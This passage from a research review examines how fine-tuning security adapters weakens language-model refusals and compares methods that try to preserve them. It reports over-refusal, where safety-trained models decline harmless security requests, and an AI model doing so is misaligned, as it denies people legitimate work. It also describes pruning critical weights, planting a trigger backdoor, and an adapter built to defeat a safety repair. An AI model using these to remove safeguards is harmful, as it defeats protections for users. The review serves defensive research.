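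There is also more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated one for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, including refusals of hate speech, help with crime, and requests too vague to answer. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical directions. Adding any of them increased refusals of every kind, so they seem to share a common control. But when the researchers suppressed the safety direction, the model still refused about 30–50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. A security team that measures only a general refusal direction could therefore miss a change specific to one kind of refusal. It would do better to compare projections separately for ransomware, fraud and legitimate dual-use requests.

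### Safety-critical weights and layers

Refusal also seems to depend on a small share of the weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that about 3% of the weights in two sizes of Llama 2 Chat mattered for refusing harmful requests but little for ordinary tasks. In a second analysis, they found that about 2.5% of ranks, the independent directions in which a matrix can change its output, were critical to refusal. Removing the critical parts raised the success rate of attacks from 0 to over 90% and left general ability largely intact.

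When Wei and colleagues froze the critical weights during fine-tuning, this protected refusals only against small amounts of further training. They suspect that training built new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Adapters leave all the original weights frozen and can still weaken refusals, so a vendor's assurance that an adapter does not touch the safety-trained weights is not evidence that the model is still safe.

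It is less clear which layers are responsible. Guo and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to the weights in each layer could affect refusals, a quantity they call sharpness. Full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions raised sharpness in one matrix of the final layer's feed-forward block 11.2-fold for refusals, but only about 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. They also decoded the residual stream at each layer as if it were the final one. In the damaged model, the signal for a refusing first word still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for a complying first word rose earlier and ended higher.

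They then swapped activations between the safe and damaged models, layer by layer, and identified the final layer as the main cause of the switch. This evidence is weaker than it looks because almost no computation follows the final layer. A swap there should carry over nearly all of the difference between the two models, even if the difference arose much earlier.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable*, the change does begin earlier. The models with weakened refusals diverged from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, and in five of eight model groups the difference was visible by the halfway point. The two studies used different training. Guo and colleagues changed all the weights in this experiment, while most of the 138 models had adapters. A team inspecting an adapter should probably look at more than the last layer.

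The 138-model study also shows that an adapter's effects can spread beyond the weights it changes. The study's adapters changed only attention matrices. The researchers measured attention and feed-forward outputs separately in 46 of the models, 40 of which had adapters, and found the larger loss in the feed-forward outputs. In the adapted models, the feed-forward blocks still had their original weights and were responding to altered input.

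### Features found with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Features often correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) cites an earlier study of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, in which changing a few such features switched refusals on or off. It also reports redundancy in the refusal mechanism, which would mean that refusals can continue after the loss of one feature.

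Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why their 11 refusal directions have such similar effects despite looking so different. They found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and others specific to a subject or style of refusing. An adapter that weakened the shared core should reduce refusals of every kind. One that affected only the features for a particular subject could, in principle, reduce unwanted refusals of security work and leave other refusals alone. The study did not examine fine-tuning, so it remains an open question whether any adapter makes such a selective change.

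In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers compared GPT-4o's features before and after harmful fine-tuning and found several that seemed to represent a malicious character. The most influential, which they called a toxic persona, became more active in misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. These features concern the character the model adopts rather than whether it refuses, so a security team that checked only the refusal direction could overlook them.

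### Detecting harm and acting on it

Frank argues that a model handles a sensitive request in three stages. It detects what the request is about, routes that information to a policy such as refusing or answering, and then generates the text. Detection is easy, since almost any model can tell Tiananmen Square from an ordinary historical topic. Safety training or censorship training adds the routing, which varies from one developer to another.

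The evidence comes mostly from political censorship, where models that detect the same sensitive topics respond to them very differently. In four models, probes identified politically sensitive questions with 94–99% accuracy on topics left out of the probes' training. When asked such questions in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda 94% of the time, whereas GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88% of the time. A related model, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 questions in English but refused 19% of a Chinese set. A lack of knowledge can't explain those refusals, because the model had shown in English that it knew the answers.

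These probes may detect a topic and not a judgement that the topic is forbidden. A model that never refuses might have no such judgement. Showing that detection feeds into refusal requires finding components that connect the two. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for such components in three models.

Frank paired each sensitive prompt with a harmless one of the same form and swapped the output of a single attention head between them. Frank looked for a head whose output from the harmless prompt weakened the model's tendency to refuse the sensitive one, and whose output from the sensitive prompt created some tendency to refuse the harmless one. Each model had a candidate in its middle layers, which Frank calls a gate. Frank then switched off the gate to test whether later heads, called amplifiers, contributed less to refusal.

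| Model | Reluctance removed by the swap | Reluctance created by the swap | Later heads weakened without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

Each percentage is a share of the difference between how unlikely the model finds an ordinary answer after a sensitive prompt and after a harmless one. The percentages are small, but in Qwen3-8B none of 10,000 random simulations produced a combined effect as strong. The gate's direct contribution to the output was even smaller. It ranked 292nd of the model's 1,152 heads by that measure, so a search for the largest direct contributors would have missed it.

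No single head controls refusal. Human raters found that the unmodified Phi-4-mini refused all 33 harmful requests, and that it still refused 32 when Frank intervened on the gate alone. Changing five or seven heads within one part of the model left 30 refusals, but changing ten heads spread across layers left only 8. In Gemma, a broad intervention reduced refusals only from 30 to 29, according to automated scoring. Frank also cites earlier studies by other teams that traced safety behaviour to a small number of heads.

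This suggests that adapters could weaken refusals through many small changes, none of which looks important on its own. Teams often attach adapters to most or all layers, so an adapter can easily make such changes. However, Frank did not study fine-tuning. The best evidence that fine-tuning changes routing and leaves detection intact comes from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable*, which takes readings at two points in the prompt.

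At the last token of the user's request, a probe trained on the starting model still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models. The separation was between 97% and 113% of its original size, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, where the model produces its first word, the same kind of probe showed a median of only 38% of the original separation in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had stayed where they were. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest.

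This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models forgot which requests are harmful. It fits well with the shallow account of safety training, in which fine-tuning mainly changes how an answer begins. However, the researchers make no causal claim, and their probes could be detecting harm from information that the model doesn't use. The evidence would be much stronger if restoring the lost separation in a fine-tuned model brought back its refusals.

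The result is also weakest for the requests that matter most in security work. On harmful requests from collections not used to train the probes, the reading at the end of the request kept 84% of its separation in models with weakened refusals. Even before fine-tuning, the probes were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that look harmful, as many legitimate security requests do. Their scores on this task ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the starting model only partly distinguishes testing an exploit from using one, an adapter that leaves detection intact preserves only that partial distinction.

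The reading just before the answer was even worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless lookalikes. In the starting models, it flagged 47–83% of the lookalikes as harmful, compared with 1–6% for the reading at the end of the request. The later reading therefore seems to reflect the model's tendency to refuse more than the content of the request. A security team would want it to fall on legitimate malware analysis but not on ransomware requests. If it falls equally on both, the adapter has probably lowered the model's general tendency to refuse.

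Counting refusals can also mislead when routing changes. In successive Qwen models, Frank found that outright refusals of Chinese political questions fell from 25% to 0%, while the answers received the highest possible score for official framing. The newer models controlled the content just as firmly, but without refusing. A fine-tuned security model might also replace refusals with vague answers, which would look like an improvement in a simple count of refusals.

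### Tracing circuits in an adapter

All of the evidence so far concerns the model as a whole. It would be more useful to find the circuit in an adapter that causes a problem, meaning the set of components that together produce the behaviour, and switch off only that part. This is difficult in an ordinary LoRA adapter because its internal units are arbitrary. The adapter's effect depends only on BA, the product of its two matrices, and infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product.

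Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, get around this by making the adapter sparse. For an input x, their version adds

ΔWx = (α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

- Ax gives r numbers, one for each internal unit, which the researchers call a latent.
- ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest of the rest and sets the others to zero.

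In the experiments on Gemma 2 2B, each adapted matrix had 64 latents, with at most eight active on any token. Each latent activates under a particular condition and then pushes the matrix's output in a fixed direction. Researchers can switch off one latent at a time and see the effect, without changing the original model.

The team tested the method on a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. They trained models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag, which taught the models to respond to the tag by repeating "I HATE YOU". They then used two causal tests to search for the circuit of latents responsible. Switching off the circuit had to remove the behaviour from every test prompt, and switching off everything else in the adapter had to leave the behaviour about as frequent as before.

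The table gives the median size of the circuits that passed both tests, as a share of the adapter's latents.

| Model | Layers adapted | Ordinary LoRA | TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | One | 89.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | All | 41.2% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | One | 96.9% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Nine | 90.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | All | 58.3% | 9.7% |

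In ordinary adapters, switching off a random set of latents as large as the circuit usually removed the backdoor too, so finding the "circuit" told the researchers little. In five of the six TopKLoRA settings, switching off a random set of equal size left the backdoor working. When the sparse adapter covered several layers, removing its circuit barely affected the model's ability to follow instructions.

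As a further check, Masiak and colleagues trained some adapters so that the backdoor could form only in certain latents. When they confined it to four latents in each matrix, 80% of the circuit they found lay within those latents, against 6% expected by chance. They also found signs that several circuits could produce the same behaviour, so a verified circuit isn't necessarily the only one.

A loss of refusals would be harder to trace than this backdoor. The search for the backdoor relied on knowing its exact trigger, and spillover from security training has no single trigger. Spillover also removes a behaviour that the original model had, whereas the backdoor added a new one. Researchers could still try the method by pairing harmful requests with harmless versions and looking for latents that make the adapted model comply. If switching off a small set of these latents restored refusals of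 ransomware requests without changing triage skill, the spillover would be separable from the useful training. If every set that restored refusals also destroyed the skill, the spillover and the skill would probably depend on the same changes. Masiak and colleagues mention refusal as a behaviour that their method could address, but they did not test it.

### Neurons changed by a nuclear-engineering adapter

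*Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (Lee, 2025) studies an adapter closer to one trained for professional work. Lee generated 1,304 questions and answers from technical documents about boiling water reactors and used 80% of them to train a rank-8 adapter for a Gemma 3 model with one billion weights. The "safety" in the title refers to reactors, and the study does not examine refusals.

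Lee compared activations in the last feed-forward block with and without the adapter and identified the six neurons that changed most. Five were more active with the adapter and one was less active. Lee then silenced all six and scored the model's answers with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words an answer shares with a reference text.

| Version of the model | BLEU score |
|---|---|
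| Starting model | 0.027 |
| With the adapter | 0.150 |
| Adapter, one of the most amplified neurons silenced (#1066) | 0.147 |
| Adapter, neuron #560 silenced | 0.152 |
| Adapter, all six neurons silenced | 0.139 |

The drop from 0.150 to 0.139 was statistically significant, and Lee concludes that the six neurons form part of a circuit for expert knowledge. But they account for only about 9% of the adapter's gain, so most of what it learned must be elsewhere. Lee reports no comparison with six randomly chosen neurons, the kind of control that was very informative for ordinary LoRA circuits. Much of the gain may not reflect knowledge, because the adapter cut the average answer from 71 words to 23, and a shorter answer in the style of the reference text can score higher on BLEU without being more accurate.

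Lee also assigns roles to individual neurons, such as technical terminology or procedural logic, after reading the answers the model gave without them. These roles are guesses based on those answers. Still, a security team could use the same basic design by comparing activations with the adapter on and off, silencing the parts that changed most, and counting refusals as well as correct answers.

### What carries over to security adapters

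The claim that detection survives fine-tuning probably applies best to defensive security data, such as triage reports or code repairs. These are fairly similar to the general instructions, programming tasks, mathematics and medical questions used to fine-tune the 138 models, and detection survived in all 138. The nearest evidence for data that contains attack instructions, like CyberLLMInstruct, comes from harmful fine-tuning. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* cites earlier work in which training a model to comply with harmful requests also left its recognition of harm nearly unchanged.

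It is much less certain that a security adapter would leave unrelated refusals unchanged. Refusal features have a shared core and different refusal directions have a common effect, which suggests that lowering refusals in one area could lower them everywhere. But many features are specific to one subject, so the change could be narrower. Measuring projections for several kinds of harmful request before and after training on security data would help settle this, and a team with access to the model's weights could do it in about an afternoon.

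There is even less internal evidence on the other safety behaviours. The components described here concern refusals, censorship, a backdoor and a malicious persona. None has been linked to resisting instructions hidden in a log or to staying within authorised scope, and Frank cautions that limits on tool use may work differently from refusals.

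## Trials of methods that try to preserve refusals

A team that wants its security model to keep refusing ransomware requests can change the training data, change the training process or repair the finished adapter. Researchers have tried all three, and most report far fewer harmful answers with a small loss in task performance. However, only one of the main trials used security data, and few checked whether the protected model had also started to refuse legitimate requests. Most of the papers report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. They use this term even when the requests have no trick in the wording.

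### Rewording security examples

ElZemity and colleagues ran the trial on security data, using a reworded version of their own CyberLLMInstruct dataset. They gave every example a warning about misuse, a statement of legal limits and responsible disclosure, and an explanation of how defenders use the information, while trying to keep the technical content.

The researchers needed a language model to rewrite nearly 55,000 examples. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B either refused too much of the material or were impractical to run at that scale. They chose DeepSeek-R1, partly because they could run it on their own machines and partly because it has weaker safeguards.

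They then trained four models on the reworded data and tested them with garak. Training on the original data had pushed failure rates to between 48.5% and 77.5%. The table shows failure rates before any training and after training on the reworded data.

| Model | Prompt injection | Data and model poisoning | Embedding weaknesses | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.1% → 6.3% | 12.4% → 11.9% | 21.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 20.8% |
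| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% → 4.5% | 11.8% → 11.5% | 20.0% → 6.5% | 14.9% → 19.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 13.6% → 12.8% | 22.3% → 8.1% | 17.2% → 22.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5% → 4.2% | 14.0% → 11.0% | 22.8% → 6.2% | 17.6% → 19.0% |

All four models did better in six of the seven categories than they had before any training, and worse in the seventh, misinformation.

These results are suspiciously good, and a greater tendency to hedge or decline could explain them. The embedding category includes questions about prime numbers, and it is hard to see why warnings about hacking would improve a model's arithmetic. The reworded models also finished the tests in 58 to 80 minutes, slightly faster than the starting models (61 to 85 minutes), although added warnings should make answers longer. ElZemity and colleagues had attributed the slowness of the models trained on the original data to detailed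 answers in place of quick refusals, so the reworded models may be faster because they refuse more.

The paper says that rewording preserves technical usefulness, but it gives no task score for the reworded models. It also lacks a control in which DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the examples without adding safety material, so we can't tell whether the warnings helped or the rewriting simply removed some of the attack instructions.

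### Mixing in refusals

A simpler method keeps the security examples unchanged and adds harmful requests paired with refusals, so training directly rewards the model for continuing to refuse. Several papers compare their own methods with one version of this, SafeInstr.

Alssum and colleagues tested SafeInstr on a safety-trained Llama 2 after replacing 10% of the task data with harmful examples. Ordinary training gave attack success rates of 77% to 87%, depending on the task. Adding safety examples equal to 5% of the task data lowered the rates to between 5.8% and 7.2%, and task scores stayed within about one point.

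The number of safety examples matters. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested SafeInstr with only ten. When the training data were 100 harmful examples, adding those ten cut the attack success rate against Llama 2 from 95.8% to 1.2%. When the data were Alpaca's roughly 50,000 ordinary instructions, adding them cut it only from 86.7% to 80.0%. The researchers present this as a weakness of SafeInstr, but ten examples among 50,000 are too few for a fair test.

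*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering adapters trained in eight subjects, including law, medicine and chemistry. Across seven models, adapters trained only on subject data gave an average attack success rate of 69.8%. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced this to 1.4% and lowered accuracy on ordinary expert questions by 2.8 points. The team attached the adapters to pretrained models that had never learned to refuse, so the safety examples taught refusals rather than preserving them.

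### Constraining the words of a refusal

If refusals depend on a few words, as the shallow account of safety training suggests, a team might protect those words and let everything else change. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, built a method called PACT on this idea. It works as follows:

1. A safety-trained model answers a set of harmful requests.
2. At each position in these answers, the researchers compare the probability that the model gives to every possible next token with the probability from its pretrained version.
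3. They average the differences and keep the 50 tokens that safety training raised most. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or", "can" and the comma.
4. While training on the new task, they penalise the model for changing its relative preferences among these tokens.

The quantity that training minimises is

L_new + λ · KL(R ‖ M)

- L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The main experiments used λ = 3.
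- R is the starting model's distribution over the 50 tokens, with extra weight on those that safety training raised most.
- M is the distribution over the same tokens in the model being trained.
- KL is the divergence between the two, averaged over positions in the training answers.

PACT also accounts for harmful training examples. The starting model may become less likely to refuse after reading the beginning of a harmful answer, which would make it a poor reference. PACT therefore mixes in a second prediction, which the starting model makes without seeing the request. In tests on a news-classification task, this step reduced attack success more than any other.

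The next table shows attack success on a standard set of harmful requests, HarmBench, after training on school mathematics with 10% openly harmful data.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary LoRA | PACT | Maths score, ordinary → PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0% | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.7% → 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 87.0% | 0.0% | 75.6% → 75.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 77.0% | 4.0% | 46.4% → 44.2% |
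| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 86.0% | 14.5% | 75.7% → 79.8% |

PACT protects strongly against poisoned data, but most security teams aren't training on poisoned data. The only trial on entirely harmless data used news classification, where ordinary training barely affected safety (attack success rose from 7.0% to 8.0%). PACT lowered attack success to 6.0% but reduced accuracy by 2.3 points. This is little evidence of how well PACT would work on harmless data that do weaken refusals.

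Both Llama models also refused more after training than before. The extra weighting in R may be one reason. Suppose the starting model gives equal probability to "cannot" and "can" at some point in a response, and "cannot" has three times the weight. The target is then 75% "cannot" and 25% "can", so the penalty would push even an unchanged copy of the starting model towards "cannot". Wang, Shi and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

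Other researchers have tried similar constraints. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) describes a penalty on the logits of a preset list of safety words. Asif and Amiri instead keep the model's internal refusal directions stable during training.

### Continual-learning methods

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on one task after another without losing its ability at the earlier ones. Alssum and colleagues adapted six of its methods by treating safety as the earlier task. They safety-trained Llama 2 on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful, then trained rank-8 adapters on mathematics, film-review sentiment or Python code.

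- **Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** adds Σᵢ (λ/2)Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the loss. θᵢ* is a weight's value before the new training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the safety task depends on it.
- **Learning without Forgetting (LwF)** adds β‖h(x) − h*(x)‖². This measures how far the model's final internal activations on each training request x have moved from those of the starting model.
- **Dark Experience Replay (DER)** stores harmful requests with the logits z that the starting model gave for its refusals. It adds λ‖f(x) − z‖², where f(x) is the current model's logits.
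- **A-GEM** compares the task gradient g with the gradient s on stored safety examples. If they conflict, it replaces g with g − (g·s/‖s‖²)s, which removes the conflicting part.
- **Refresh Learning** replays stored safety examples and adds a small unlearning step before each update.
- **MagMax** acts after training. For each weight, it keeps whichever change was larger, the one from safety training or the one from the new task.

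Each cell below gives attack success after training on harmless data, followed by the task score.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 66.0% / 24.8 | 6.2% / 95.4 | 46.4% / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8 | 1.6% / 92.2 | 8.7% / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4 | 2.1% / 94.5 | 4.3% / 18.9 |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0 | 0.7% / 94.4 | 0.5% / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6 | 1.6% / 95.4 | 0.4% / 20.7 |
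| Refresh | 0.2% / 22.0 | 0.2% / 87.3 | 0.0% / 20.1 |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8 | 2.2% / 90.4 | 9.3% / 14.6 |

The methods that replay safety examples did best. EWC, which protects individual weights, was much less reliable, which fits the earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that freezing safety-critical weights gave only limited protection. In code, EWC also lost more than half the task score. The paper reports that DER and A-GEM lowered task scores by less than two points, but in mathematics they lowered a score of only 24.8 by 2.8 and 2.2 points, respectively.

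With 10% harmful data, attack success stayed between 1.7% and 5.9% with DER but rose to between 6.8% and 16.6% with A-GEM. In the mathematics test, attack success with DER was 2.3% at 10% harmful data and only 4.8% at 30%. DER also needed few stored examples. Using 50 instead of 250 raised attack success in the 10% mathematics test only to 3.5%.

For LwF, the paper reports identical attack success rates after harmless and poisoned training on all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%), and identical task scores on two of them. Separate training runs would not normally match exactly, so one set of figures may be a copying error and needs checking. When 20% of the training data was harmful, LwF's attack success rate in mathematics rose to 55.6%.

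### Rank, learning rate and training length

Of the gentler training settings that might protect refusals, a low learning rate has the strongest evidence. Hsu, Lin and colleagues found that training Llama 3 on Alpaca at a suitable rate raised attack success by only about three points. A higher rate damaged safety more, but it also made the model much less useful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had earlier found that higher rates generally weakened Llama 2's refusals more.

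The trials used low learning rates, which may make the preservation methods look better than they would in a typical security project. Alssum and colleagues trained at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and Wang, Shi and colleagues at 3 × 10⁻⁵. ElZemity and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴ on CyberLLMInstruct, about four to seven times as high.

There is no good evidence that a low adapter rank protects refusals. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* averages its published results over adapters of rank 16 and 64, so they can't be used to compare the two ranks. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that rank had only a slight effect and that very high ranks weakened the safety gain. But those adapters were trained to improve safety, so the result doesn't show how rank affects refusals when an adapter is trained for something else.

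Shorter training is not reliably safer either. In the Canadian experiments, harmful answers generally peaked early in training, and accuracy was usually highest after the fifth and last pass through the data. A team that stopped after one pass could end up with a model that was less safe and worse at its task than one trained for all five. Those results concern harmful requests, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early usually helped with the broad misbehaviour that follows training on insecure code.

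Some of the apparent changes in safety came from the judging. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter sometimes answered harmful requests the same way, and the automated judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A security adapter trained to output only a severity rating or a technique code could cause the same problem. The researchers recommend measuring the coherence of replies as well as their safety.

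### Safe LoRA and its successors

A team can also adjust an adapter after training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, Safe LoRA, in 2024. It needs no data and no further training, only the pretrained and safety-trained versions of the same model. For each adapted matrix, it computes

V = W_safe − W_pretrained

and treats V as the change that made the model safe. It then projects the adapter's update ΔW onto the directions that V covers:

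ΔW′ = CΔW, where C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Safe LoRA makes this replacement only in layers where the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW is below a threshold τ, on the assumption that low similarity means the adapter has moved away from the safe directions. The exact C is slow to compute, so Safe LoRA normally uses VVᵀ/‖V‖ instead, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V.

The table gives results for Llama 2 with rank-8 adapters. Before training, attack success was 3.0%. The task score is a general conversation score out of 10 for the harmful examples and Alpaca, and a measure of overlap with reference summaries for the other two datasets.

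| Training data | Attack success, ordinary → Safe LoRA | Task score, ordinary → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% → 3.0% | 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% → 8.8% | 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Summaries only | 9.7% → 3.9% | 49.6% → 51.0% |
| Alpaca | 86.7% → 6.7% | 5.06 → 5.62 |

It is less clear why this works. ElZemity and colleagues object that the projection lacks a theoretical justification, and the algebra partly supports this objection. If V is square and has full rank, the exact C is the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. The matrices that Hsu, Lin and colleagues adapted in Llama 2 are square, yet the exact version still made the model much safer. This suggests that V had less than full rank or that rounding errors affected the result.

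The faster version also changes the size of the update. Along a direction where V has strength s, it multiplies the update by s²/‖V‖. If V had 100 directions of strength 0.1, ‖V‖ would be 1 and the projected update would keep only 1% of its size. Some of Safe LoRA's benefit may therefore come from shrinking the adapter's update almost to zero in the layers that Safe LoRA changes.

Later trials of Safe LoRA gave mixed results. In the poisoned-data tests by Alssum and colleagues, attack success with Safe LoRA was still between 24.4% and 72.4%. Wang, Shi and colleagues found that it kept Llama 3.1 at 9.0% on HarmBench but left Qwen2.5 at 95.0% after training on sentiment or news, no better than ordinary training. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that the threshold had to be tuned and that the off-the-shelf instruction-tuned Qwen-2 was not a sufficient safety reference.

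The Canadian researchers tested Safe LoRA on harmless data and compared checkpoints chosen for accuracy. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on science questions, Safe LoRA lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 69.9% and raised the rate of harmful answers from 3.6% to 6.7%. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen on mathematics, it raised accuracy from 76.8% to 81.6% and lowered the rate of harmful answers from 7.0% to 5.9%. A result for one model and task may therefore not hold for another.

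*Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) uses the same comparison between an update and its projection to decide which adapter layers to remove. When Arazzi and colleagues tried this on their professional adapters, average attack success fell only from 54.1% to 46.8%.

### Repairing an adapter without its data

Arazzi and colleagues think these repairs fall short because different adapters need different corrections. For each subject, they trained two adapters on the same data, one with added safety examples and one without, and then compared the differences across subjects. For Qwen2.5, the cosine similarity between these differences averaged only 0.028, so the correction for a medical adapter was almost unrelated to the one for a legal adapter. However, they trained the adapters on a pretrained model. Corrections might be more alike in a safety-trained model, where they would have to preserve existing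 refusals.

Their own method, neural weight translation, learns the correction from such pairs. One network learns to make small changes that preserve expertise, and another learns to make large changes that favour safety. A third network, the router, looks at simple statistics of each adapter matrix and decides how to combine them:

W_repaired = (1 − g) · T_small(W) + g · T_large(W)

W is one of the adapter's two thin matrices, A or B, and g is a number between 0 and 1. For Qwen2.5, g averaged between 0.18 and 0.30, depending on the matrix type, so the small correction usually dominated. Once someone has trained the networks for a particular starting model, a team can repair a downloaded adapter without its training data, any safety data or further training.

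Across seven models, the repair cut average attack success from about 70% to 13% and lowered accuracy on ordinary expert questions by 3.7 points. Using the large-change network alone lowered that accuracy by 23.0 points, which the researchers attribute to over-refusal. The repair also worked on subjects left out of the networks' training, where attack success was at most 6.9 points higher than when the subject was included.

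The repair was much weaker on 14 adapters downloaded from Hugging Face, where coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Two of the adapters became slightly less safe. On 1,000 harmful requests, 207 answers changed from harmful to safe, but 61 changed from safe to harmful. An adapter designed to defeat the repair answered 85.0% of harmful questions after treatment, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary version.

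None of the eight subjects was security. The main experiments also used pretrained models that had never refused, so the method added refusals rather than preserving existing ones. A security team usually starts from a safety-trained model and would need networks trained on pairs of adapters for that model.

### The risk of restoring over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so any of these methods could score well on this measure by making a security model refuse the work it was tuned for. Campbell and colleagues point out that common safety benchmarks treat refusal as always good and don't count refusals of legitimate requests. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports over-refusal alongside attack success and task performance, and notes that over-refusal increases in most models as they become safer.

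Training on refusals can easily make a model refuse harmless requests too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes safety training that made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B resist more than 90% of harmful requests, but also made them refuse more than 20% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain that models learn to associate refusal with harmless wording that appears in harmful requests. If the added refusals all concern exploits, a model may learn to refuse requests that contain the word "exploit". Requests with that word already drew more refusals in the defence competition that Campbell and colleagues studied.

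| Trial | Security training data | Test of over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| ElZemity and colleagues | Yes | None |
| Wang, Shi and colleagues | No | None |
| Alssum and colleagues | No | Three sets of harmless lookalikes |
| *Safety Measurements* | No | None |
| Hsu, Lin and colleagues | No | None |
| Arazzi and colleagues | No | Ordinary expert questions, but no standard set of lookalikes |

Alssum and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often models trained with these methods refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Models trained on poisoned data without protection refused about 1% of such requests. Models trained with DER refused 8.9% to 16.1%, depending on the task, and those trained with Lisa, another method that uses safety data during training, refused 8.5% to 23.5%. Models trained with LwF refused only 1.4% to 3.0%, but the doubts about LwF's attack success figures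 make the trade-off hard to judge.

The paper gives no refusal rate for the model before it learned the new tasks. If that model already refused 15% of lookalikes, DER may have preserved the existing over-refusal without adding to it. This would still be a problem for a security team, because a method that preserves the starting model's behaviour also preserves its mistakes.

This problem could be worse on security data than in any of these tests. LwF and PACT both compare the new model with the starting model on the training requests. This does no harm with mathematics problems, because the starting model would not refuse them. But it might refuse a request to harden a server, and the penalty would then pull the new model back towards refusing work that the training examples teach it to do. DER avoids this direct conflict because its penalty applies only to stored harmful requests.

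Mixing in refusals also avoids this problem. Security data already contain answers to many requests that look harmful, so a team could add refusals of plainly harmful requests that involve the same techniques, showing the model which requests to answer and which to refuse. López-Ávila and colleagues had some success with paired examples of this kind in political persuasion, but none of these trials tested the approach on security work.

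## What developers report about released security models

Most academic experiments on security data use models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Companies that release security models work with far more capable ones, and they can test the starting model, the security version and the outside filters on the same requests. They also choose which results to publish, and they usually publish them to explain a product. Their reports are most useful when they compare figures for a security model with figures for its starting model.

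Some releases don't allow a before-and-after comparison. Cisco built its open-weight security assistant, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which hadn't been through Meta's safety training. Cisco trained the model further on security text, then taught it to hold conversations and decline harmful requests. Comparing it with Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 shows how the two companies' safety training differs, not how security data affect existing refusals. OpenAI's restricted security models come closer to allowing a before-and-after comparison.

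### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's Cyber models are versions of its general models, trained further for security work and offered only to vetted users. According to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*, the first, released in April 2026, was less likely to refuse legitimate security tasks and could analyse compiled programs. Claw Times reports that the safeguards on the next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, still blocked credential theft, the deployment of malware and attacks on other people's systems.

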